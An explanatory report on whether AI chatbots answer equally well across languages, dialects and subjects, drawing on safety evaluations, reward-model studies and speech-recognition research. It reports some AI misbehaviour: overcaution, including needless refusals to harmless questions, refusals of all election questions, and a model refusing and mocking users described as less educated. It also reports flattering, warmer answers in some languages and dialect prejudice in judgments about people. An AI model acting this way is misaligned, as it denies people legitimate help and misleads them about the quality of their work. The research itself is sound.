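Revenue can also change on its own. When OpenAI began showing advertisements to free users in India, it could start earning money from their Hindi conversations, while the amount of Hindi on the web stayed much the same. If OpenAI then began fixing errors in Hindi faster than in languages where it showed no advertisements, that would be better evidence that money influences which errors get fixed than any ranking of languages by GDP.

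## Are answers equally safe and honest in every language?

A model that handles Maltese as well as English may still behave worse in Maltese. It learns most of a language from ordinary text, but it learns in post-training when to refuse, when to admit doubt, when to send someone to a doctor and when to ask which country's law applies. If nearly all of that training is in English, good behaviour in Maltese depends on how well the model applies what it learned in English.

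Developers also test ability and behaviour separately. For example, Anthropic publishes Claude's scores on a general-knowledge test in Swahili and Yoruba. It tested harmful requests for Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages, but not in those two, according to its *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model.

### Harmful help and needless refusals

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a large gap in safety between a few dominant languages and many others. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, stresses that researchers should measure both failures to refuse harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, because training a model to avoid the first can cause the second.

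To measure that gap, government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere jointly tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full test had 699 requests about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's rules, though some languages were tested on only part of it. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were relevant and harmless. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Every language was within about 10% to 15% of English.

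English didn't come first in everything. On privacy, its rate of acceptable answers was about 8% below the best language's for one model and about 14% below for the other.

Safety training can also make a model less useful in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open-weight models with counterparts that lacked their safety training. They used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program might. Both versions of each model answered 300 of these in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and another model, GPT‑5-mini, picked the more helpful answer. The team then calculated

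safety cost = share of questions on which the version without safety training gave the more helpful answer

extra cost in a language = safety cost in that language − safety cost in English

Suppose the version without safety training beats the safety-trained version on 50% of English questions and 62% of Korean ones. Safety training then puts Korean speakers at a 12-percentage-point disadvantage relative to English speakers. Poor Korean alone wouldn't produce this difference, since both versions are about equally good at Korean.

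Safety training generally reduced the models' usefulness more in the other five languages than in English. In most cases it also did less to prevent harmful answers. Qwen3 lost little usefulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect there. In Chinese, safety improved about as much as in English, yet most of the models still lost more usefulness.

Refusals explained most of the extra loss of helpfulness on the hardest set of questions but little of it on the other two. On those two sets, much of the loss came from answers that gave fewer practical steps and covered less. A Korean speaker can see a refusal and complain about it, but she can't tell from a thin answer that an English speaker would have got a fuller one.

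Thai was an exception for Meta's Llama 3.3, which officially supports Thai but none of the other four languages. Its safety training improved safety slightly more in Thai than in English, though with slightly greater drawbacks. Yoon and colleagues think this suggests that deliberate work on a language helps. Meta supported Thai but not Korean, even though South Koreans are much richer than Thais, so its choice of languages evidently didn't follow income per head. However, all four models date from 2024 or 2025. AI models also did the translating and judging, so weaknesses in their Thai or Korean may have affected the results.

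Safety can also vary among the languages of a single country. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested three models in six languages and found them most consistent in Hindi and Marathi and less reliable in Kannada and Gujarati. The study suggests that models become less consistent as a language gets farther from English, but Gujarati is closely related to Hindi. Income doesn't explain the order either, because Karnataka and Gujarat, where most Kannada and Gujarati speakers live, are richer per head than most of the Hindi-speaking north. Hindi and Marathi do have more speakers than the other two languages. The models also differed greatly from one another. One refused more than two-thirds of harmful requests on average, while another usually refused fewer than a fifth.

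### Invented facts and admitted doubt

Honesty is harder to compare across languages, because a judge has to know the facts as well as the language. In the institutes' joint test, invented or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological father, a model replied with a barely intelligible biography that described him as a film star born in 1984.

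A Telugu speaker would probably see that something had gone wrong there. Differences in how readily a model challenges people are much harder to notice. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* analysed 309,815 conversations in which people had asked Claude for something subjective, such as advice. The conversations covered three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website, with roughly 5,000 for each combination. Claude labelled the values expressed in each answer, and the researchers used those labels to place the answers on four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour.

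After the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Claude's answers were still warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more praise for people's ideas and work. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and more requests for evidence. English answers also expressed the most caution, and Dutch answers were the most open about Claude's own errors. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and form different impressions of how good it is.

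Some of these differences may be a matter of politeness, which varies between languages. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable, but it suspects that training Claude to express consistent values works better in languages with more data. Users may not help it find out, because people often like praise, as OpenAI discovered with its flattering update to GPT‑4o. Someone whose weak business plan gets a warm response in Hindi is unlikely to report the response as an error.

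### Health advice

There is less evidence about health advice. In Gabriel and colleagues' small study, even the capable commercial model did somewhat worse in Hausa than in English.

Anthropic's system card covers a related subject, messages about suicide and self-harm. Through the API, with no added instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.30% of messages that suggested a risk and refused none of the harmless ones. In the Claude app, it responded safely to all the risky messages and refused 0.45% of the harmless ones. These are very good results, but each figure combines all the languages tested, so they don't show whether Hindi speakers are as safe as English speakers. They also measure only how Claude responds to a person in distress, and a model could do that well in Hindi but still get a dose wrong.

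### Election answers in English and Spanish

Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers and a great deal of text online, but six AI models answered questions about American elections less well in Spanish than in English. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), compared 2,400 answers the models gave in June 2026 to 20 questions about each of ten states. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions, such as whether people can vote by mail, and analysts checked the answers against official rules. In English, 71% were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish.

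| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | more than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than 20 |

Gemini was nearly as good as GPT‑5.5 in English but lost about three times as much in Spanish. A company that tested only in English would have missed this.

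Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, which accounts for six points of the 16-point gap. The other ten came mostly from answers that were correct but left out a deadline, an exception or some of the accepted documents. On whether people could vote by mail in their state, 77% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so they wouldn't have looked incomplete, and a voter might learn of an omission only when an official rejected the ballot.

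According to ISD, de la Fuente told the fact-checking outlet Factchequeado that one possible reason was a shortage of sources in Spanish. But the models cited a similar mix of sources in both languages, and de la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the models mostly left out information they had. A lack of commercial interest probably doesn't explain such poor answers either, since Spanish is a major language and the answers were about the United States, a leading market for every American AI company. The share of a state's people who speak Spanish was not strongly correlated with how complete the answers were.

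The other five questions for each state were leading questions about disputed or false claims, such as voting by noncitizens. The models did almost equally well in both languages here, rejecting the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Journalists have checked many of these claims, so models have plenty of material to draw on. But one in six Spanish answers had no links to sources, compared with about 3% of English ones.

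ISD asked each question only once and chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so typical answers may be better. It reached five of the six models through an API, and their apps might answer differently. It tested the versions available to free users, though some companies have since released newer ones. An earlier test reported by Fortune (2024) also found more errors in Spanish, with mistakes in more than half of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones. That test used different questions and older models, so the two can't be compared to measure progress.

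A company can also treat languages equally by refusing to answer in any of them. In 2024, Democracy Reporting International put ten questions to four chatbots in ten European Union languages. Google then restricted Gemini's answers about elections in all ten languages, and in a later test Gemini refused every question about the electoral process, according to Euronews. The refusals avoided wrong answers but also left users without information on how to vote.

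### Rules from the wrong country

An answer can be fluent and complete but correct only for someone who lives in another country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about matters such as taxes, unemployment insurance and protection from discrimination, without naming a country. They gave each prompt to four American and three Chinese models in both English and Chinese, once with no added instructions, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one assumed. The table averages the results for the seven models.

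| Added instruction | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 75% | 53% |

With no added instructions, most answers in English compared several countries or gave only general principles. When the models had to give a single answer, three-quarters of the English answers assumed US rules. An English prompt made all seven models, including the Chinese ones, more likely to assume US rules.

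Suppose a Chinese-speaking worker in Germany loses her job and asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance. She may get a clear account of China's system and look for an office that doesn't exist in Germany. A student in Kano who has given up on Hausa and asks in English about tenants' rights may also get an answer based on American law. Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants in Canada correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians.

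People in this position asked because they didn't know the rules, so they have little reason to complain. An American annotator might not catch the error either, since the answer is correct where the annotator lives. Wang and Suresh suggest that feedback from annotators in the United States and the large amount of American text in English may both reinforce the American default. Their study can't separate these causes. The Chinese results point towards text as the cause, at least for the American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so their models are unlikely to have learned to assume China's rules from paying customers there.

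The prompts were bare phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", but people asking for real help often mention where they are, and some chatbots can estimate a user's location. The labels are fairly reliable, since a second annotator agreed with the first on 83.3% of a sample of 150 answers. Nobody has measured how often people act on the wrong country's rules.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask which country the user means, or begin by stating which country's rules it is describing. This requires no additional legal knowledge. Developers could train models to do this and test for it in any language, although a chatbot that asked too often would be tiresome.

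### Which languages developers test

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests covered 16 areas of its usage policy.

| Claude Fable 5.1, all seven languages combined | API, no added instructions | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered harmlessly | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |

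The app did better on harmful requests because Anthropic gives the model standing safety instructions there. A charity that builds its own service on the API would have to write such instructions itself. However, Anthropic also applies some safeguards that these tests left out.

A combined figure can hide a poor result in one language. If six languages scored 97% and a seventh scored 80%, with equal numbers of requests in each, the combined score would be 94.6%, almost exactly Fable 5.1's score through the API. Nothing suggests this happened, and Anthropic attributes most of the drop from its previous model's 96.34% to requests about illegal substances. But in its study of Claude's values, Anthropic mentions that its system cards have reported differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests, so separate figures would be useful.

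The seven languages do not include Spanish, Portuguese, German, Japanese, Indonesian, Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba or Hausa. In February 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic began reporting how much less accurate its models are in some low-resource languages than in English, but those figures measure ability rather than safety or honesty.

OpenAI worked with outside researchers in 2024 to test GPT‑4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and shared a translated test of truthfulness that other developers could use. OpenAI reports that the much newer GPT‑6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than its predecessor and makes fewer needless refusals. These overall improvements may be larger in some languages than in others.

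Revenue alone can't explain Anthropic's choice of seven languages. Germany and Japan each have an economy at least twice the size of South Korea's, yet Korean is included and German and Japanese are not. The number of users doesn't fully explain it either, because Portuguese, Indonesian and Dutch are also missing, though they are among the 20 most common languages on Claude's website. Anthropic may have wanted variety, since the seven languages use six different scripts.

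The government institutes' choice of languages depended more clearly on who could grade the answers. They wanted some languages with a lot of text and some with little, and picked ones their own staff knew well. The test included Kiswahili but not Hausa, and Kenya took part but Nigeria did not. Canada's institute handled Cantonese, whose speakers live mostly in southern China. Research outside government can depend on a single person. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tests whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in Somali. It used an AI judge, and one author, a native speaker, checked a sample of the judge's decisions.

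AI judges are cheaper than human graders but can't yet replace them. Vij and colleagues found that their AI judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it contained a warning, even though the model had then helped anyway. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, even though the language has rich speakers and plenty of text.

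Graders also need to know the local law. One request in the joint test treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone there copy the poem would not have been wrong.

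## Dialects and social groups within one language

A chatbot can also serve some users of a language better than others. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. If a chatbot misunderstands only one of two Chicago neighbours, one writing in this dialect and the other in standard American English, there are several possible reasons. The two groups may differ in income, people may look down on one of the dialects, or the training data may contain very little of it. The size of the national economy and a general shortage of English text can't explain the difference, because both neighbours live in the same country, write in English and see the same price for ChatGPT Plus.

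These conditions occur in different combinations elsewhere, which helps to distinguish them. Bavarian speakers live in one of Germany's richest regions but seldom write anything official in Bavarian. Nigerian English has far more potential speakers than Irish English, but most of them are much poorer.

### Replies to ten kinds of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested two early ChatGPT models on letters, text messages and social media posts in ten varieties of English. For each variety they listed ten distinctive features, such as the missing article in the Kenyan "All I wish you is happy stay", and counted how many of the features in the messages also appeared in GPT‑3.5's replies. The replies kept 78% of the features of standard American English and 72% of those of standard British English, but only 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian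 and 10% for Kenyan. For Irish, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American English, they kept between 2% and 4%.

Ireland and Singapore are far richer per head than India, Nigeria or Kenya, so income doesn't explain this order. The order follows the number of potential speakers more closely, perhaps because larger populations write more of the text that models learn from. But the counts are small, as the Irish messages contained only 26 distinctive features, of which one survived.

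A reply in standard English can still be a good one, so the team also had native speakers rate 879 replies. On average, they rated GPT‑3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to the two standard ones. They also thought it understood the messages 9% less well, yet they rated the same replies 10% more respectful. Most of the raters lived in Europe and North America, so people in Lagos or Delhi might judge differently.

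Imitating the user's dialect didn't solve the problem. When the team told both models to match the writer's style, GPT‑4 understood the messages better than GPT‑3.5, but raters found 18% more stereotyping in its replies. One speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect.

Those models are old, but newer ones still do worse in African American English. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested four families of models, including GPT‑5.5, on problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning. Each problem came in a standard version and an African American English version with the same meaning. Every family did worse on the African American English versions.

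The way models split text into tokens explains little of this gap in accuracy. African American English needed 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English, which is about 5% more if standard English averages 1.4. When Elle made nine smaller models read the problems one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from what the models learned during training.

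### What reward models learn about dialect

Reward models could be one source of the difference. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, from a common test of reward models. They used rules to convert the questions and answers into African American English, changing the grammar and spelling but keeping the meaning. A reward model that scored answers only on their content would rate the same answer higher in both versions.

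All 17 reward models in the study were less accurate on the converted version, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked in standard English for their partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a number. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the answer with the number scored higher. When a user asked for help interpreting blood test results, a cautious answer scored higher in standard English, but an eager offer to review the results scored higher in African American English.

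It is less clear that reward models penalise the dialect itself. All 17 models scored the converted answers lower than the originals, but speakers of the dialect had rated the output of one set of conversion rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets and their translations into standard English. Six models scored the standard versions significantly higher, and nine scored the African American English versions higher. The low scores for the converted answers may therefore partly reflect odd spelling. Elle later found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated tokens found only in African American English but often penalised the dialect in longer passages, by amounts that depended on the task and the model.

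The reward models' scores were more consistent on how a chatbot should reply. When the question was in African American English, all 17 models scored a standard English answer above the same answer in dialect. Some users would also prefer standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Other speakers might still want the dialect.

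### Judging people by how they write

A model can also harm people who never use it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, showed models a tweet in standard or African American English and measured which words they were likely to use to describe the writer. The models linked African American English to more negative traits, such as laziness, and this bias also affected their hypothetical decisions about jobs and crimes. Yet when a prompt mentioned African Americans by name, the models described them fairly positively. This contrast was greatest in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT‑4. The feedback had apparently taught them to avoid openly racist statements without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

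In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three models from 2024, including DeepSeek‑V3 and a small GPT model. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. They rated African American English less favourably when shown one tweet at a time. The difference grew when they were shown both versions together, and grew further when the dialects were named.

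When an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, the employer is the paying customer. An applicant who is ranked lower because of dialect never sees the rating and can't complain about it. The employer may not notice the error either, in which case neither of them sends the developer any feedback.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training a small version of Llama 3.1 to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the bias for several traits when tweets were presented separately, but not reliably when they were presented side by side. A developer that tested only single tweets could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had fixed the problem.

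### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

Models can answer the same question differently depending on information about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short description of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some on school science and the rest on common misconceptions. The descriptions varied the user's education, fluency in English and country.

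On questions about misconceptions, GPT‑4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for users described as less educated and for users described as non-native speakers than when they were given no description of the user. The drops were smaller on science questions, and GPT‑4's were not significant. Accuracy fell most for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers.

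Claude refused to answer those users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no information about the user. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. One refusal included the phrase "mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there". Claude also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects such as nuclear power and women's health. It answered the same questions correctly for other people, so the failure was in its alignment rather than its ability.

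Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human feedback contributed, because raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They didn't test this. They also acknowledge that their invented users were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking about science. But a chatbot with a memory may already have a record that someone left school early or is still learning English.

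Later work suggests that stating an identity and sounding like a member of a group can have opposite effects. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3‑VL, to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to Wikipedia's than their answers to standard English prompts. However, answers to dialect prompts were also more negative, especially about politics and religion.

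In Haq and Saldías's study, only the instruction was in dialect, and native speakers didn't write it. The study varied race, nationality and dialect but not schooling or fluency. Its results therefore don't settle whether current models still give worse answers to people who seem less educated.

### When software mishears the question

Many voice products turn speech into text before the model receives it. If the product transcribes a dialect speaker's words wrongly, the model answers a different question. Typing avoids this problem, so transcription errors matter most to people who can't easily type, including some of those OpenAI hopes to reach in India through voice.

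Researchers measure these mistakes with

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). The gap was just as wide when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests pronunciation caused the systems more trouble than grammar or vocabulary did. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, classes this as a failure the companies did not disclose before or after it became public.

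*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight systems on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences. Of the seven ethnic groups, Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine systems. Speakers also reported their own socioeconomic status, so the results give some idea of whether it explains the gap. The table shows error rates for three of the systems.

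| System | Black | White | Low status | Medium status | Affluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3‑ASR‑1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Canary‑Qwen‑2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| Whisper large‑v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 3.7% |

Affluent speakers had the lowest error rate in all nine systems, so income may play some part. But medium-status speakers did worse than low-status speakers in eight of the nine, which a simple effect of income wouldn't produce. In six systems, the gap between Black and white speakers was proportionally wider than the gap between low-status and affluent speakers. Comparing Black and white speakers of the same status would be a better test.

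Qwen makes few errors for anyone here, but three times as many for Black speakers as for white speakers. The ratio in 2020 was less than two. Reading aloud is easier to transcribe than an interview, so these figures don't show how much the technology has improved. Conversation remains harder to transcribe. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) measured error rates of 28.5% to 56.4% for conversational African American English in five older or smaller systems. The smallest did best, possibly because its training data was much larger and more varied.

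A new version can also reduce errors for one group and increase them for another. Between the medium and large‑v3 versions of OpenAI's Whisper, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 10.2% for Black speakers. In a separate set of recordings, it rose from 13.2% to 19.0% for people with Indian accents, largely because the larger version added words nobody had said. It transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

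In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the gap in error rates between accents changed across 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Picking the worst accent makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical accent, but it doesn't explain why most of them didn't shrink significantly.

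Part of the reason may be what developers test. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports accounted for different accents, while mainstream American English was always included. A developer will therefore notice if a new system gets worse at American English, but may miss a much larger decline on other accents. For English speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, one 2023 system from Meta had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than the system released before it.

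### How a dialect error survives correction

Developers can overlook a dialect at several stages, beginning with the training text. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that automatic filters for quality and offensive language remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections of training text.

Human annotators who compare chatbot answers may be biased against African American English. According to Mire and colleagues, earlier studies found that annotators were more likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive, but applying this to chatbot answers is an inference from a different task. Mire and colleagues also found that the datasets used to train reward models contain little African American English, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy even if no annotator was prejudiced.

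A correction made in standard English may also carry over poorly to other dialects. Elle compared how different texts would change a model's parameters during pre-training. A standard English text and its African American English version changed the parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated standard English texts did. This is surprising, because models can tell that the two versions mean the same thing. The experiment didn't test corrections made after release, so it only suggests that a fix in one dialect might not reach the other.

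Finally, users adapt their language. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. Mire and colleagues describe similar frustration in later interviews, and the extra work of switching to standard English in advance to get better results.

When a Black American switches from African American English to standard English before typing, the switch hides the error even more thoroughly than switching from Hausa to English does, because a company that sorts its conversations by language counts both dialects as English. Her votes also count as feedback on standard English, where [the reward model averages her preferences with everyone else's](#).

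Researchers have measured the scarcity of dialect in training data, the lower accuracy of reward models and the gaps in finished products. The evidence that people switch comes only from interviews, and nobody has counted how many do or how many complaints companies miss as a result. Nor has anyone followed a single dialect error through all these stages in a commercial model.

### Income, prestige or representation?

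In *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023) compared these explanations directly. They tested translation on 30 dialects and speech recognition on 33, in languages including Arabic, Spanish, Bengali and Swahili. They checked which measures correlated with performance relative to the best-served or standard form of each language. In the table, a positive correlation means performance was better where the measure was higher.

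| Measure | Translation into English | Translation from English | Speech recognition (multilingual models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income per head | 0.31 | 0.16 | −0.44 |
| Total national income | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Population | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Vocabulary similar to the best-served form | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

People in richer countries got somewhat better translations into English but worse speech recognition. Of the four measures, only similarity of vocabulary had a strong, consistent link to performance. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that systems handle a dialect well mainly when it happens to resemble the one in the training data, regardless of how many speakers it has or how rich they are.

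The models are several years old, and the income figures describe whole countries, so they can't capture differences between groups within the United States. But later work also found no consistent link with money. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) examined how models represent dialects because earlier studies had found inconsistent economic and social effects. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) found that ten models generally knew the vocabulary of Spain best. For the other countries, scores on one kind of question correlated with the amount of digital material from the country, and scores on another kind correlated with how closely its vocabulary resembled Spain's. Spain is also richer than most of the other countries, so this result alone can't rule out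 an effect of income.

Elle notes one pattern that does loosely match the incomes of the corresponding groups in the United States. Appalachian, African American and Chicano English need more tokens than standard English, while Indian and Singaporean English need fewer. With only five dialects, this could easily be a coincidence. Singaporean English also often leaves out small words, which would shorten it regardless of its speakers' income.

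German dialects are a better test of prejudice, because many of their speakers are well off. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. It tests models on seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, both spoken in the prosperous south. Every model associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made decisions that reflected those associations. The models' prejudice matches an old German stereotype more closely than it matches regional wealth, though dialect speakers may still earn less than their neighbours.

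The shortage of dialect in training data probably explains most misunderstandings, while low prestige better explains the contempt. The two problems need different remedies. Kantharuban and colleagues found that training on a small amount of dialect text sometimes closed the gap in translation completely but sometimes barely helped. Where the problem is prejudice, more text could make it worse if that text mocks the dialect's speakers.

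*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) found that most models understood idioms from Quebec much less well than idioms from France. Quebecers who wanted a model to understand them had to use an expensive commercial one or switch to the French of France. Quebec is rich, so many people there could pay, but that hadn't been enough to make most developers' models understand them.

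## Which subjects get attention

Two people who write equally good English may still get answers of different quality if one asks about computer code and the other about planting maize. If companies fix errors in some subjects faster than in others, how much people benefit depends on what they ask about.

### What people use chatbots for

In 2024, users of Microsoft's free chatbot in poorer countries were more likely to use it mainly for schoolwork, while those in richer countries were more likely to use it mainly for leisure. Daepp and Slaughter compared each country's income per head with the share of its users who had each main purpose.

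| Main purpose | Correlation with national income per head |
|---|---|
| Schooling | −0.64 |
| Paid work and job hunting | −0.38 |
| Personal care, including health | 0.52 |
| Leisure | 0.69 |
| Household tasks | 0.76 |

Schooling was the main purpose for most users in two-thirds of countries. Household tasks and personal care together were the main purpose for fewer than 10% of users.

Students may be the first people in poorer countries to try chatbots. Daepp and Slaughter also suggest that workers in richer countries may have been paying for other chatbots, in which case their work wouldn't appear in Microsoft's data. But Claude, which has paid plans, shows a similar pattern. In November 2025, the share of Claude use devoted to coursework was highest in the poorest countries, and the share for personal use was highest in rich ones, according to Anthropic (2026). People's needs may therefore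 really differ between countries, though Anthropic thinks much of the pattern depends on which kinds of people take up AI first.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Work and coursework each made up about a fifth of the total. Health was the largest topic in India and Brazil, at 8% to 9% of conversations, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan.

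The study describes its typical user as a student or gig worker, but that partly reflects how participants were recruited. They came from Clickworker, a website that pays people to do small online tasks, and were paid to share their chat histories. Two-thirds were men, and most were young. A sample with more office workers would contain more work conversations and probably fewer about earning money online. The study also misses people who reach AI through WhatsApp or use Gemini. The finding that most use is personal is more reliable, since it held in every age group.

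Subject and language are also connected. In India, 89% of the conversations in which people gave ChatGPT a task were in English, compared with 69% of those in which they mainly shared feelings or reflections. Most of this difference came from the subjects people discussed. The exact figures are uncertain because the program that sorted the conversations often mislabelled them as sharing feelings. But if the pattern is real, errors in personal advice are more likely than errors in code to occur in Hindi or another language in which companies get less feedback.

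### What businesses use them for

Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and they use Claude for a different mix of tasks than individuals do. In November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up 46% of API traffic and 34% of conversations on Claude.ai, the website for individuals. One in ten API records involved fixing software errors. Office and administrative work, such as managing email and processing documents, made up another 13% of API traffic. Education made up 15% of conversations on Claude.ai.

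The contrast is sharper at OpenAI. The company's *Enterprise signals* reports that its coding agent, Codex, produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined in June 2026. This figure overstates how often those customers ask for code, because agents use many more tokens than chats do and some people use Codex for other work.

On individual ChatGPT plans, the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%, and programming made up a small share, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the leading uses in August 2026 were practical guidance, writing and looking for information. Such figures leave out Codex and business plans, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes, so they probably understate technical work. Still, individual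 use is shifting away from work, while OpenAI expects much of its growth to come from work. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes enterprise subscriptions as key to the company's long-term revenue, though personal use could help it sell advertising.

Some subjects also use far more computing than others. Anthropic (2026) compared the tokens that Claude used in work conversations with the US wages of people who normally do each task. Marketing managers earn about twice as much per hour as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. There were large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A correct answer about a medicine can be short, so a company that charges by the token would earn little from it,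 even if the answer matters a great deal.

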